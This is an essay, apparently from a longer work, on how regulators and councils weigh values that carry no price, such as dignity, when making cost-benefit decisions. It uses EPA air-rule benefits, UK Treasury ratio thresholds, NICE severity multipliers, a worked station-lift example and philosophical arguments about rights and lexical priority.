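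Some critics of the new policy also distrusted the old figures. Susan Dudley, who ran the White House's regulatory office under President George W. Bush, writes in *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the EPA cannot simply leave these benefits out, though it had tended to exaggerate them. She wants more research on which particles are linked to harm and whether they cause it, and would put a higher value on saving a child than on saving an 80-year-old.

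The policy reaches beyond turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email that told staff to put the new wording into all clean-air rules, including the planned repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Courts may be slow to intervene. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer who once led the EPA's air office, said in an interview summarised by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), that the EPA has to consider costs and benefits but that courts had not said how. But in 2008 a federal appeals court held that another agency had acted arbitrarily by failing to monetise the benefits of lower greenhouse gas emissions. Masur and Posner, who cite the case, say such rulings are rare.

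### Britain tries to rely less on ratios

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) dealt with a different complaint, that decision makers pay too much attention to effects that have prices. A 2020 review had found that government decisions were often "heavily reliant" on benefit-cost ratios. Five years later, councils, regional bodies and others told HM Treasury that this was still happening. They particularly disliked thresholds that allow a project funding only if its ratio is above, say, 1 or 2.

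A threshold can rule out a project whose main benefit has no price. The station lift has a ratio of 0.94, which would rise to 1 if the passengers' dignity were worth £43,000. To reach a threshold of 2, it would need £1.45 million in benefits, so their dignity would have to be worth about £768,000. Thresholds also affect how officials spend their time. HM Treasury heard that people preparing proposals put disproportionate effort into finding benefits they could price, because only those would raise the ratio.

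This evidence comes from consultation, and people whose projects were rejected have a reason to blame the method. HM Treasury did not count how many good projects the thresholds had stopped. It found no conclusive evidence for another common complaint, that ratios are systematically higher in London and the south-east. But it admitted that it could not rule out this bias, because departments published too little about their decisions.

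The manual's February 2026 edition tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio is below a threshold. It says that a project with a ratio below 1 may be value for money, and that officials should not use ratios to compare projects with different aims. Projects with low ratios must still face rigorous scrutiny.

Four months later, HM Treasury reported on progress without figures for how decisions had changed. It said the new approach would shape investments such as Northern Powerhouse Rail, but conceded that new guidance does not change decisions on its own. Outsiders could judge the effect from the business cases for major projects, which departments have had to publish since June 2025. But by June 2026 five departments had published fourteen between them, and some others had published none of those they should have.

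If departments start to publish, researchers could count how many projects with low ratios win approval. They would also have to read the reasons, because a rise would not prove that unmeasured values were being given proper weight. Ministers could also use the new freedom to fund projects they favour for political reasons. The experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that a ratio may keep influencing ministers after the threshold is gone, since it is still the easiest thing in the file to compare.

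### Who gains when an effect has no number?

Companies that would have to pay for a regulation often gain when its benefits are not quantified, because their costs usually are. In 2017 the EPA wanted to repeal a rule that protected wetlands. According to Sinden, it took benefits that it had previously quantified and reclassified them as unquantifiable, which cut the estimated total by 85% to 90%. The estimated benefits had been greater than the rule's costs, and now they were smaller.

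Something similar may happen with air pollution. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* quotes a critic who says that the fossil fuel industry and the EPA in President Trump's first term spent years trying to keep the benefits of reducing fine particles out of public view. Polluters would gain even if officials sincerely doubt the estimates.

Agencies that want to regulate can also gain from leaving benefits unquantified. Masur and Posner suspect that officials would rather call a benefit unquantifiable than publish a figure that shows their own rule failing a cost-benefit test. When the Department of Labor required federal contractors to do more to recruit veterans, it cited equity and concluded that the benefits justified the costs, without estimating how much veterans would gain. Veterans on average had higher incomes and lower unemployment than other Americans,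 so the rule may not have helped the people who most needed it.

When the US Treasury required everyone who received federal benefits to accept electronic payment, it listed the "intangible emotional costs" to people who feared the change but did not quantify those costs. Masur and Posner think it could have looked at how much time and money these people spent to avoid electronic payment, or asked how much money they would accept to switch.

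It is hard to tell which side gains more overall, because both audits cover mainly rules that agencies issued. If officials abandoned a rule because they could not price its benefits, it would not appear in either sample. There are signs that this happens. According to Sinden, Lisa Heinzerling, a former senior EPA official, reported that staff there were "deeply wary" of rules whose costs were high compared with their priced benefits. In Masur and Posner's sample, rules with priced costs but no priced benefits cost about $150 million each on average, compared with about $750 million when both were priced. Officials may have avoided expensive rules that they could not defend with numbers, or they may have done less research on cheap ones.

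In all these cases, the agency that wanted a particular result also decided whether an effect could be measured. Masur and Posner would limit this power by making agencies publish their best guess when data are poor, collect evidence after the rule takes effect, and then revise the guess. This would work better for deaths from air pollution than for dignity, where later evidence may not settle the value. For the turbine rule, the EPA would have had to keep an estimate of the health benefits, with as wide a range as it thought honest, and explain why it had moved away from $670 million.

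## Does taking a value into account differ from giving it special weight?

A councillor who asks for dignity to get its "proper weight" in a decision about a station may mean that the council should stop ignoring it. Or she may mean that dignity should count for more than money, or that no saving could justify carrying passengers up the steps. These demands can lead to different decisions.

### Five ways a value can enter a decision

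A value can be one consideration among others, so that the council gives it the weight it seems to deserve and compares it with the costs. It can get a multiplier, so that it counts for more than a comparable benefit of another kind. It can have lexical priority, so that other considerations only break ties. It can be a constraint, which rules out any option that violates it, however good the option's other effects are. Or it can be a constraint that applies only until the loss from obeying it passes a threshold.

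In this example, which leaves the swifts aside, a thrifty council is choosing between the lift, the long ramp and staff on call. It judges that letting all 30 wheelchair users travel unaided is worth £30,000. The ramp provides 60% of that benefit and staff on call provide none. (The sums are only there to show the arithmetic, and the councillors could make the same comparisons in words.) The constraint is that at least one wheelchair user must be able to enter the station unaided.

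| How independence enters | Lift | Long ramp | Staff on call | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −£43,000 | −£23,000 | −£3,000 | Staff on call |
| As one consideration, worth £30,000 | −£13,000 | −£5,000 | −£3,000 | Staff on call |
| With a multiplier of 1.5 | +£2,000 | +£4,000 | −£3,000 | Long ramp |
| With lexical priority | Most independence | Less | None | Lift |
| As a constraint | −£13,000 | −£5,000 | Ruled out | Long ramp |
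| As a constraint that yields if obeying it costs over £15,000 | −£13,000 | −£5,000 | −£3,000 | Staff on call |

Valuing independence at £30,000 does not change the decision. A value can be given all the weight it deserves and still be outweighed, so a decision that goes against dignity does not prove that anyone neglected it.

With a multiplier above about 1.7, the council would choose the lift, just as it would under lexical priority. The two rules would lead to different choices if the lift's shortfall were £900,000. A council that doubled the weight of independence would then refuse the lift, while one that gave independence lexical priority would still build it.

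A constraint is less demanding than lexical priority because the council only has to satisfy it. Once some wheelchair users can enter unaided, the constraint gives the council no reason to prefer the lift to the ramp, and the council can choose between them by ordinary weighing.

In the last row, the cheapest option that obeys the rule costs £20,000 more than staff on call. This exceeds the £15,000 threshold, so the rule no longer applies. It would still apply if the threshold were £25,000. Any exact threshold looks arbitrary, since an extra cost of £15,001 is hardly different from one of £14,999. The threshold also shows the most the council will pay to keep its rule, which is awkward for a councillor who supported the rule to avoid putting a price on dignity.

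### Extra weight compared with what?

The council has no unit of dignity, so a councillor who proposes to count dignity double has no measured amount to double. Someone who values it at £30,000 and doubles that figure will vote the same way as someone who starts at £60,000 and doesn't, although only the first thinks that dignity is getting special treatment.

One baseline is the weight that dignity would get if somebody measured it. If a careful survey would find that people would pay £30,000 for the passengers' independence, the baseline would be £30,000. Sunstein suggests that such a figure might be a lower bound or a place to start, and argues that officials cannot avoid assigning some value to dignity. This baseline works well when a number is missing only because nobody did the research, but badly when different methods give different answers, as they did for sewage flooding. If no sum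 of money is equivalent to dignity, the baseline does not exist.

Another baseline is the weight people give to the value in other choices. Suppose the council spent £20,000 last year so that ten people could enter the library unaided. At the same £2,000 a person, independence at the station would be worth £60,000. A councillor who values it at £45,000 would then be giving it extra weight compared with the survey, but too little compared with the library spending. If the council has neglected dignity for years, its past choices are a poor guide because they gave dignity too little weight.

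The most important baseline is the weight that the reasons for the value support. Those reasons include how many people staff carry, how often, how much those people mind being carried, and whether they can travel another way. The survey and the library are useful only as evidence about this weight. The council cannot look the weight up, so it has to reach it using the tests of consistency, information and acceptance that apply to any unmeasured judgement.

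On this last baseline, dignity's ordinary weight is whatever the reasons support, even if that is a great deal, so nobody should want it to have extra weight. A request for special weight makes sense only if it means something more definite, such as counting one benefit for more than another of the same size, or treating dignity as a constraint.

### Correcting for neglect

People tend to favour whatever has a number, a bias Chang and colleagues called quantification fixation. Suppose the reasons support valuing the passengers' independence at £40,000, but councillors who see the costs in pounds treat it as worth £20,000 and so choose staff on call. If their chair tells them to double the weight they were inclined to give it, they will choose the ramp, which is the right choice at £40,000. The doubling restores independence's ordinary weight without making it more important than anything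 else.

The same instruction would mislead councillors who had no bias, because they would raise their figure from £40,000 to £80,000 and build the lift. A correction therefore needs evidence of neglect, and it should end when the neglect ends. Since nobody knows how large the bias is for a value like dignity, changing how officials present the options is safer than using a multiplier.

Someone who corrects for neglect must also treat all neglected values alike. If councillors overlook passengers' dignity because it has no number, they probably overlook the swifts for the same reason, and the swifts count against the lift. A councillor who wants to correct for the neglect of dignity but not of the swifts must think dignity is more important. That may be true, but evidence that people overlook values without numbers does not support it.

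### Is being unmeasurable ever a reason for more weight?

Many unmeasurable things are trivial. For example, some residents may have a faint liking for the old station sign that no analyst has put a figure on. If a value deserved extra weight because it had no number, this faint liking would deserve extra weight too.

If values got extra weight for being unmeasurable, research could also make a value less important. If an economist found a sound way to measure the passengers' loss, it would no longer get the extra weight, even though staff would still be carrying the same people up the same steps.

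A better argument is that people often refuse to price what they care about most, so the lack of a price may be a sign of importance. It is a weak sign, because most of the missing numbers in American analyses were missing for lack of research. And once the council knows why people refuse to price dignity, it should weigh that reason and ignore the missing price. Bayefsky objects that a price gives dignity the wrong kind of value, not that it gives dignity too low a value. This objection supports describing dignity in words, but not giving it more weight.

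Uncertainty can also justify giving a loss more weight than a best guess would, because a small chance that the loss is very large raises its expected size. If the loss may be permanent, as with the swifts, the council has a further reason for caution. But both reasons apply equally to losses that have a price, such as flood damage.

A value therefore never deserves special weight just because it cannot be measured. But that can be a reason to suspect that people have neglected the value, or that it is important or uncertain, and the council should then investigate which is true.

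### Counting the same thing twice

Special weight makes it easy to count one reason several times, because values such as dignity overlap with others. Bayefsky notes that dignity is bound up with liberty, equality, safety and independence. An analyst who lists "independence", "dignity" and "equal access" and gives each £30,000 has credited the lift with £90,000, perhaps for the single fact that passengers can board unaided.

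The council can check whether the items are separate by imagining that one is fully satisfied and asking whether any complaint remains under the others. If wheelchair users could enter by themselves but only through the goods yard, they would have independence but still have a complaint about their standing, so those two items are separate. If the only complaint about dignity is that staff carry people, a lift that ends the carrying also resolves that complaint, so dignity is not a separate item.

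A council can also count the same reason twice, first in a price and then in a multiplier. If wheelchair users said what they would pay for the lift, their answers probably included something for avoiding humiliation, so a councillor who adds dignity afterwards should add only what the survey missed. A council might also multiply by 1.5 because people overlook dignity and by 1.5 again because dignity is important, for a total weight of 2.25. Both steps are legitimate if the reasons are distinct. But if the only evidence that dignity is important is that people overlook it, the council has counted one reason twice.

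Counting people's wishes about others can also give some people extra weight, in a subtler way. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they approve of swimmers. If the town counts their wishes too, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as his own. Fardell notes that analysts often separate people's concern for others from their own well-being for this reason. The council would have to make the same separation if it added residents' sympathy for the passengers to the passengers' own gains.

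### A multiplier in use: severe illness

British health policy has a multiplier with a clear baseline. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises new medicines for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which must fund those that NICE recommends. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in a state that the public rates half as good counts as 0.5. A standard questionnaire describes each state by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, but not by dignity.

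By default, NICE counts every QALY equally. It usually considers a medicine good value if each extra QALY costs no more than £25,000 to £35,000 (£20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026), but there is no exact cut-off. Above £25,000, a committee looks explicitly at how certain the estimate is, at health inequalities, and at benefits that QALYs do not capture. At this point the committee can consider dignity, among other things, without putting a number on it.

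NICE introduced a severity multiplier in January 2022. The weight it gives depends on how much future health patients lose under current treatment, compared with other people of the same age and sex. NICE measures the loss both in QALYs (the absolute shortfall) and as a share of the QALYs that patients would otherwise have had (the proportional shortfall), and uses whichever gives the higher weight.

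| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| At least 18 QALYs | At least 95% | 1.7 |

*Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024, updated September 2026), NICE's guide to the calculation, gives a simplified example. Patients aged 20 would normally live to 80 in full health, which is 60 QALYs. With the disease, they live to 70 at half the quality of life, which is 25 QALYs. The absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 58%. However, the cut-offs apply to discounted QALYs. At NICE's rate of 3.5% a year, the absolute shortfall is about 13, so the weight is 1.2, not the 1.7 that a shortfall of 35 would give.

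Suppose a medicine costs £42,500 more than current treatment and adds one QALY. With a weight of 1, its cost per QALY is above the usual range, but a weight of 1.7 reduces the cost per weighted QALY to £25,000, the bottom of the range. NICE asks for results with and without the weight so that anyone can see its effect. It accepts that it may recommend a medicine even though the NHS would produce more health by spending the money elsewhere, and says there is a moral case for valuing these patients' gains more.

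This is special weight in the full sense, because the QALY already measures the patients' health and NICE is not making up for a missing number. Yet NICE's manual uses the term "modifiers" both for factors that the QALY cannot include and for value judgements, so the same term covers corrections for omissions and claims of greater importance. To avoid counting severity twice, NICE gives it no extra weight in the programme for very rare diseases, where severity already helps determine which treatments are admitted.

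### Where the 1.7 came from, and whether the public agrees

NICE previously gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that extended the lives of people with less than two years to live. According to Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, NICE chose the new multipliers and cut-offs to keep the average weight per decision about the same, so that the change would not cost the NHS more. It did not base them on a finding that severe illness matters 1.7 times as much. The average did stay about the same, at 1.125 in the first 91 decisions under the new rule, compared with 1.116 when the researchers applied the same weights to 464 earlier ones. About a quarter of the 91 got a weight of 1.2, and 11% got 1.7.

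The public does seem to want some priority for severe illness. Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, surveyed 990 people using person trade-offs. The typical respondent's weight for severe illness levelled off at about 1.7, meaning that they saw helping 100 severely ill patients as equal to giving 170 mildly ill patients the same benefit. But respondents thought a condition was severe once patients lost about 50% of their future health, while NICE's cut-off is 85%. The pharmaceutical industry's trade association paid for the survey, and its members would sell more if NICE lowered the cut-off.

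Other surveys give very different weights. Hayes and colleagues cite a review in which, on average, a gain to a severely ill person was worth two to three times the same gain to someone less ill, but individual estimates ranged from less than one to more than 100. This is good evidence that people favour giving the severely ill some priority, but the estimates vary too widely to give much support to any particular multiplier.

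NICE also commissioned a public dialogue with 30 people, held in workshops between July and September 2025. Many accepted from the start that severe conditions should get more weight. Very few had realised that money for a new treatment comes out of other NHS care, and learning this changed their views significantly. Many then wanted NICE to use the multiplier rarely, and for highly effective treatments. They also found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary. Thirty people cannot represent the country, but their reaction suggests that surveys which don't mention the effect on other patients will overstate support for the extra weight. A larger study of public preferences began in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

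### What the extra weight costs other patients

The Department of Health and Social Care assumes that existing NHS services produce one QALY for about every £15,000 spent. If that is right, spending £42,500 on the hypothetical medicine means other patients lose about 2.8 QALYs. The patient who gets the medicine gains one, or 1.7 after weighting. So even someone who fully accepts the multiplier should think the spending does more harm than good.

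The result depends on the £15,000 figure. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists estimates from £5,000 to £18,317, all for years before 2014, and today's figure could be higher. NICE's own range also reflects more than health. The UK government wanted control of the threshold partly so it could consider industrial policy and economic growth.

Patients who lose other care because of a new medicine may be severely ill too. *NICE's new methods* objects that NICE weights the health of patients who gain from the medicine but not the health of those who lose care. If both groups are equally ill, they should get the same weight, and the multiplier should make no difference. NICE doesn't know which patients lose care, which surprised people in the public dialogue. *Modifying NICE's Approach to Equity Weighting* concludes that NICE's earlier weighting reduced the population's health even after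 adjustment for equity.

According to *NICE's new methods*, drugs that passed under the old end-of-life rule gave patients about 12,401 QALYs a year between 2009 and 2011 and deprived other patients of between 18,330 and 27,496. Multiplied by 1.7, the gain comes to about 21,100, which falls between the two estimates of the loss. Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Population-health impact of new drugs* that the new drugs NICE recommended from 2000 to 2020 produced 3.75 million QALYs, and that the same money would have produced 5 million in existing services. Their figures predate the severity multiplier and cover all new drugs, so most of that loss has causes other than special weighting.

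Larger multipliers displace more health gains elsewhere. For very rare diseases, NICE's threshold starts at £100,000 per QALY and can rise to £300,000 when the gain is very large. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* estimates that each QALY gained at those prices displaces between 6 and 60 QALYs elsewhere.

These calculations are possible only because both sides of the exchange are measured in QALYs. If the council gave dignity a multiplier of 1.7, nobody could calculate what the evening bus passengers had lost as a result in the same unit. The council could still identify who would be worse off because of the extra weight, and ask what they would lose.

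### The case for priority: liberty and rights

Some philosophers think certain values should not be open to this kind of exchange. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls gave equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, lexical priority over economic gains, meaning that a government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, not to make people richer. Rawls argued that as a society grows wealthier, further wealth matters less to its members than the freedom to live by their own convictions.

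This priority covers only a short list of liberties, and it applies only once a society is well enough off for people to exercise them. Rawls also accepted that lexical rankings in general can't be strictly correct, but he thought this one a useful approximation under favourable conditions. His principle would plausibly apply if steps kept wheelchair users out of a polling station, but it is much less clear that it covers how they board a train.

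Dworkin called rights "trumps" over the general good. Someone with a right to speak may do so even if his silence would make the public somewhat happier. But Dworkin allowed that a government may override a right to protect the rights of others, to prevent a catastrophe or even to obtain a clear and major public benefit. Rights, on his account, are therefore constraints that hold only up to a threshold.

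Part of Dworkin's argument for rights concerns the double counting in the swimming pool example. If residents dislike seeing wheelchairs at the front entrance, adding up everyone's preferences counts their contempt, and wheelchair users lose partly because others think less of them. In practice nobody can filter out such preferences, so a right protects people from them. On this argument, a right corrects an error in the total and need not imply that its holder's interests matter more than other people's.

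### Urgent needs

Needs can have a claim to priority that strong desires lack. T. M. Scanlon gave the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Other people still have a stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build it. The urgency of a claim therefore depends on what is at stake, not only on how much the person would give up to satisfy it.

That supports putting urgent needs ahead of mere wishes in most cases, but not giving them absolute priority. According to Fardell, even theories that tie needs to moral duties usually allow other reasons to outweigh the duty to meet a need. Needs also compete with each other. Culyer points out that the real cost of using resources in one way is the best alternative use forgone, so a government that spends more than necessary on one need leaves others unmet. If the money for the lift would come from home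 care, a rule that needs come before money will not help the council decide, because both uses meet needs.

### Dignity as a constraint: the hijacked aircraft

The best-known legal case for treating dignity as absolute comes from Germany. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an aviation security law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if that was the only way to stop the hijackers from using it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in February 2006.

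The court held that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their dignity. The state would be treating them as objects by using their deaths as a means to save others. The court rejected the reply that the passengers would die soon anyway, because a life has the same protection however short it is. It also noted that officials on the ground would rarely know for certain what was happening on board. The state must protect the people whom the hijackers threaten, but only by means that the constitution allows.

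The court treated dignity as a pure constraint. It did not compare numbers, so on its reasoning the result would be the same whether the aircraft threatened 50 people or 5,000. However, it found that dignity would not protect the hijackers in the same way if they were alone on board, and it did not decide what the state may do against an attack that aims to destroy the constitutional order itself.

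The ruling limits what a state may do to people. It does not require the state to promote dignity as much as possible, nor does it determine how much a council should spend on lifts. A campaigner who argues that the council must build the lift whatever it costs, because dignity is inviolable, has moved from a constraint to lexical priority without justifying that step.

### When absolute priority goes wrong

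If one value has absolute (lexical) priority, the smallest gain in it outweighs any loss in the others. A council that gave independence this priority would have to spend £1 million so that one more passenger could board unaided once a year, even if that meant closing the library and cancelling the evening bus. The other values would hardly ever matter, because they would only break ties, and two plans rarely give exactly the same amount of independence.

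A defender can limit the priority to things that a government can provide in full, such as an equal vote. Once everybody has one, the government can turn to other matters. This reply works for Rawls's liberties but not for health, safety or a beautiful landscape, which can always improve a little.

Constraints don't demand endless improvement, but they are hard to apply to risk. A rule against any policy that might kill an innocent person would forbid building roads. A government can instead forbid only intended killing, or only risks above a certain level, but setting that level requires weighing again. For most of what a council does, a constraint with a high threshold is easier to defend than an absolute rule, even though nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies.

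### Do people mean it when they refuse to trade?

In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they would not trade for any benefit, such as the survival of species in a natural forest. People who held such values tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference, and to feel angry at the thought of a trade. If they literally refused every trade, they would spend everything they had to prevent the smallest harm to a forest, which nobody does.

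They often soften their refusals. In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that people became less absolute after trying to think of counterexamples, and that many accepted a trade when the harm was small or unlikely. Some had apparently said "never" because they hadn't thought of a hard case.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that people object even to thinking about certain trades. In one study, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on an operation to save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock also found that many opponents of a market in human organs objected less if they supposed that it would save lives and that poor people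 would get help to buy organs. Describing a choice as one between lives, rather than between lives and money, can make it acceptable.

Some people still refuse to compromise when offered money. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments that presented Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees with possible peace deals. Among people who regarded the land or the right of return as sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side reduced both.

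If people who refuse to trade dignity for money can be persuaded to do so, their claim that "dignity has no price" is poor evidence for lexical priority. Their change of mind doesn't show that the trade is right either, since a clever description can persuade people as well as a good reason can. The councillors who wanted to end every indignity whatever the cost had already refused to spend £900,000 on a lift for one passenger at the rural halt. They may still be right that dignity should limit what the council can do to save money, but they would have to say how large a saving would justify overriding that limit.
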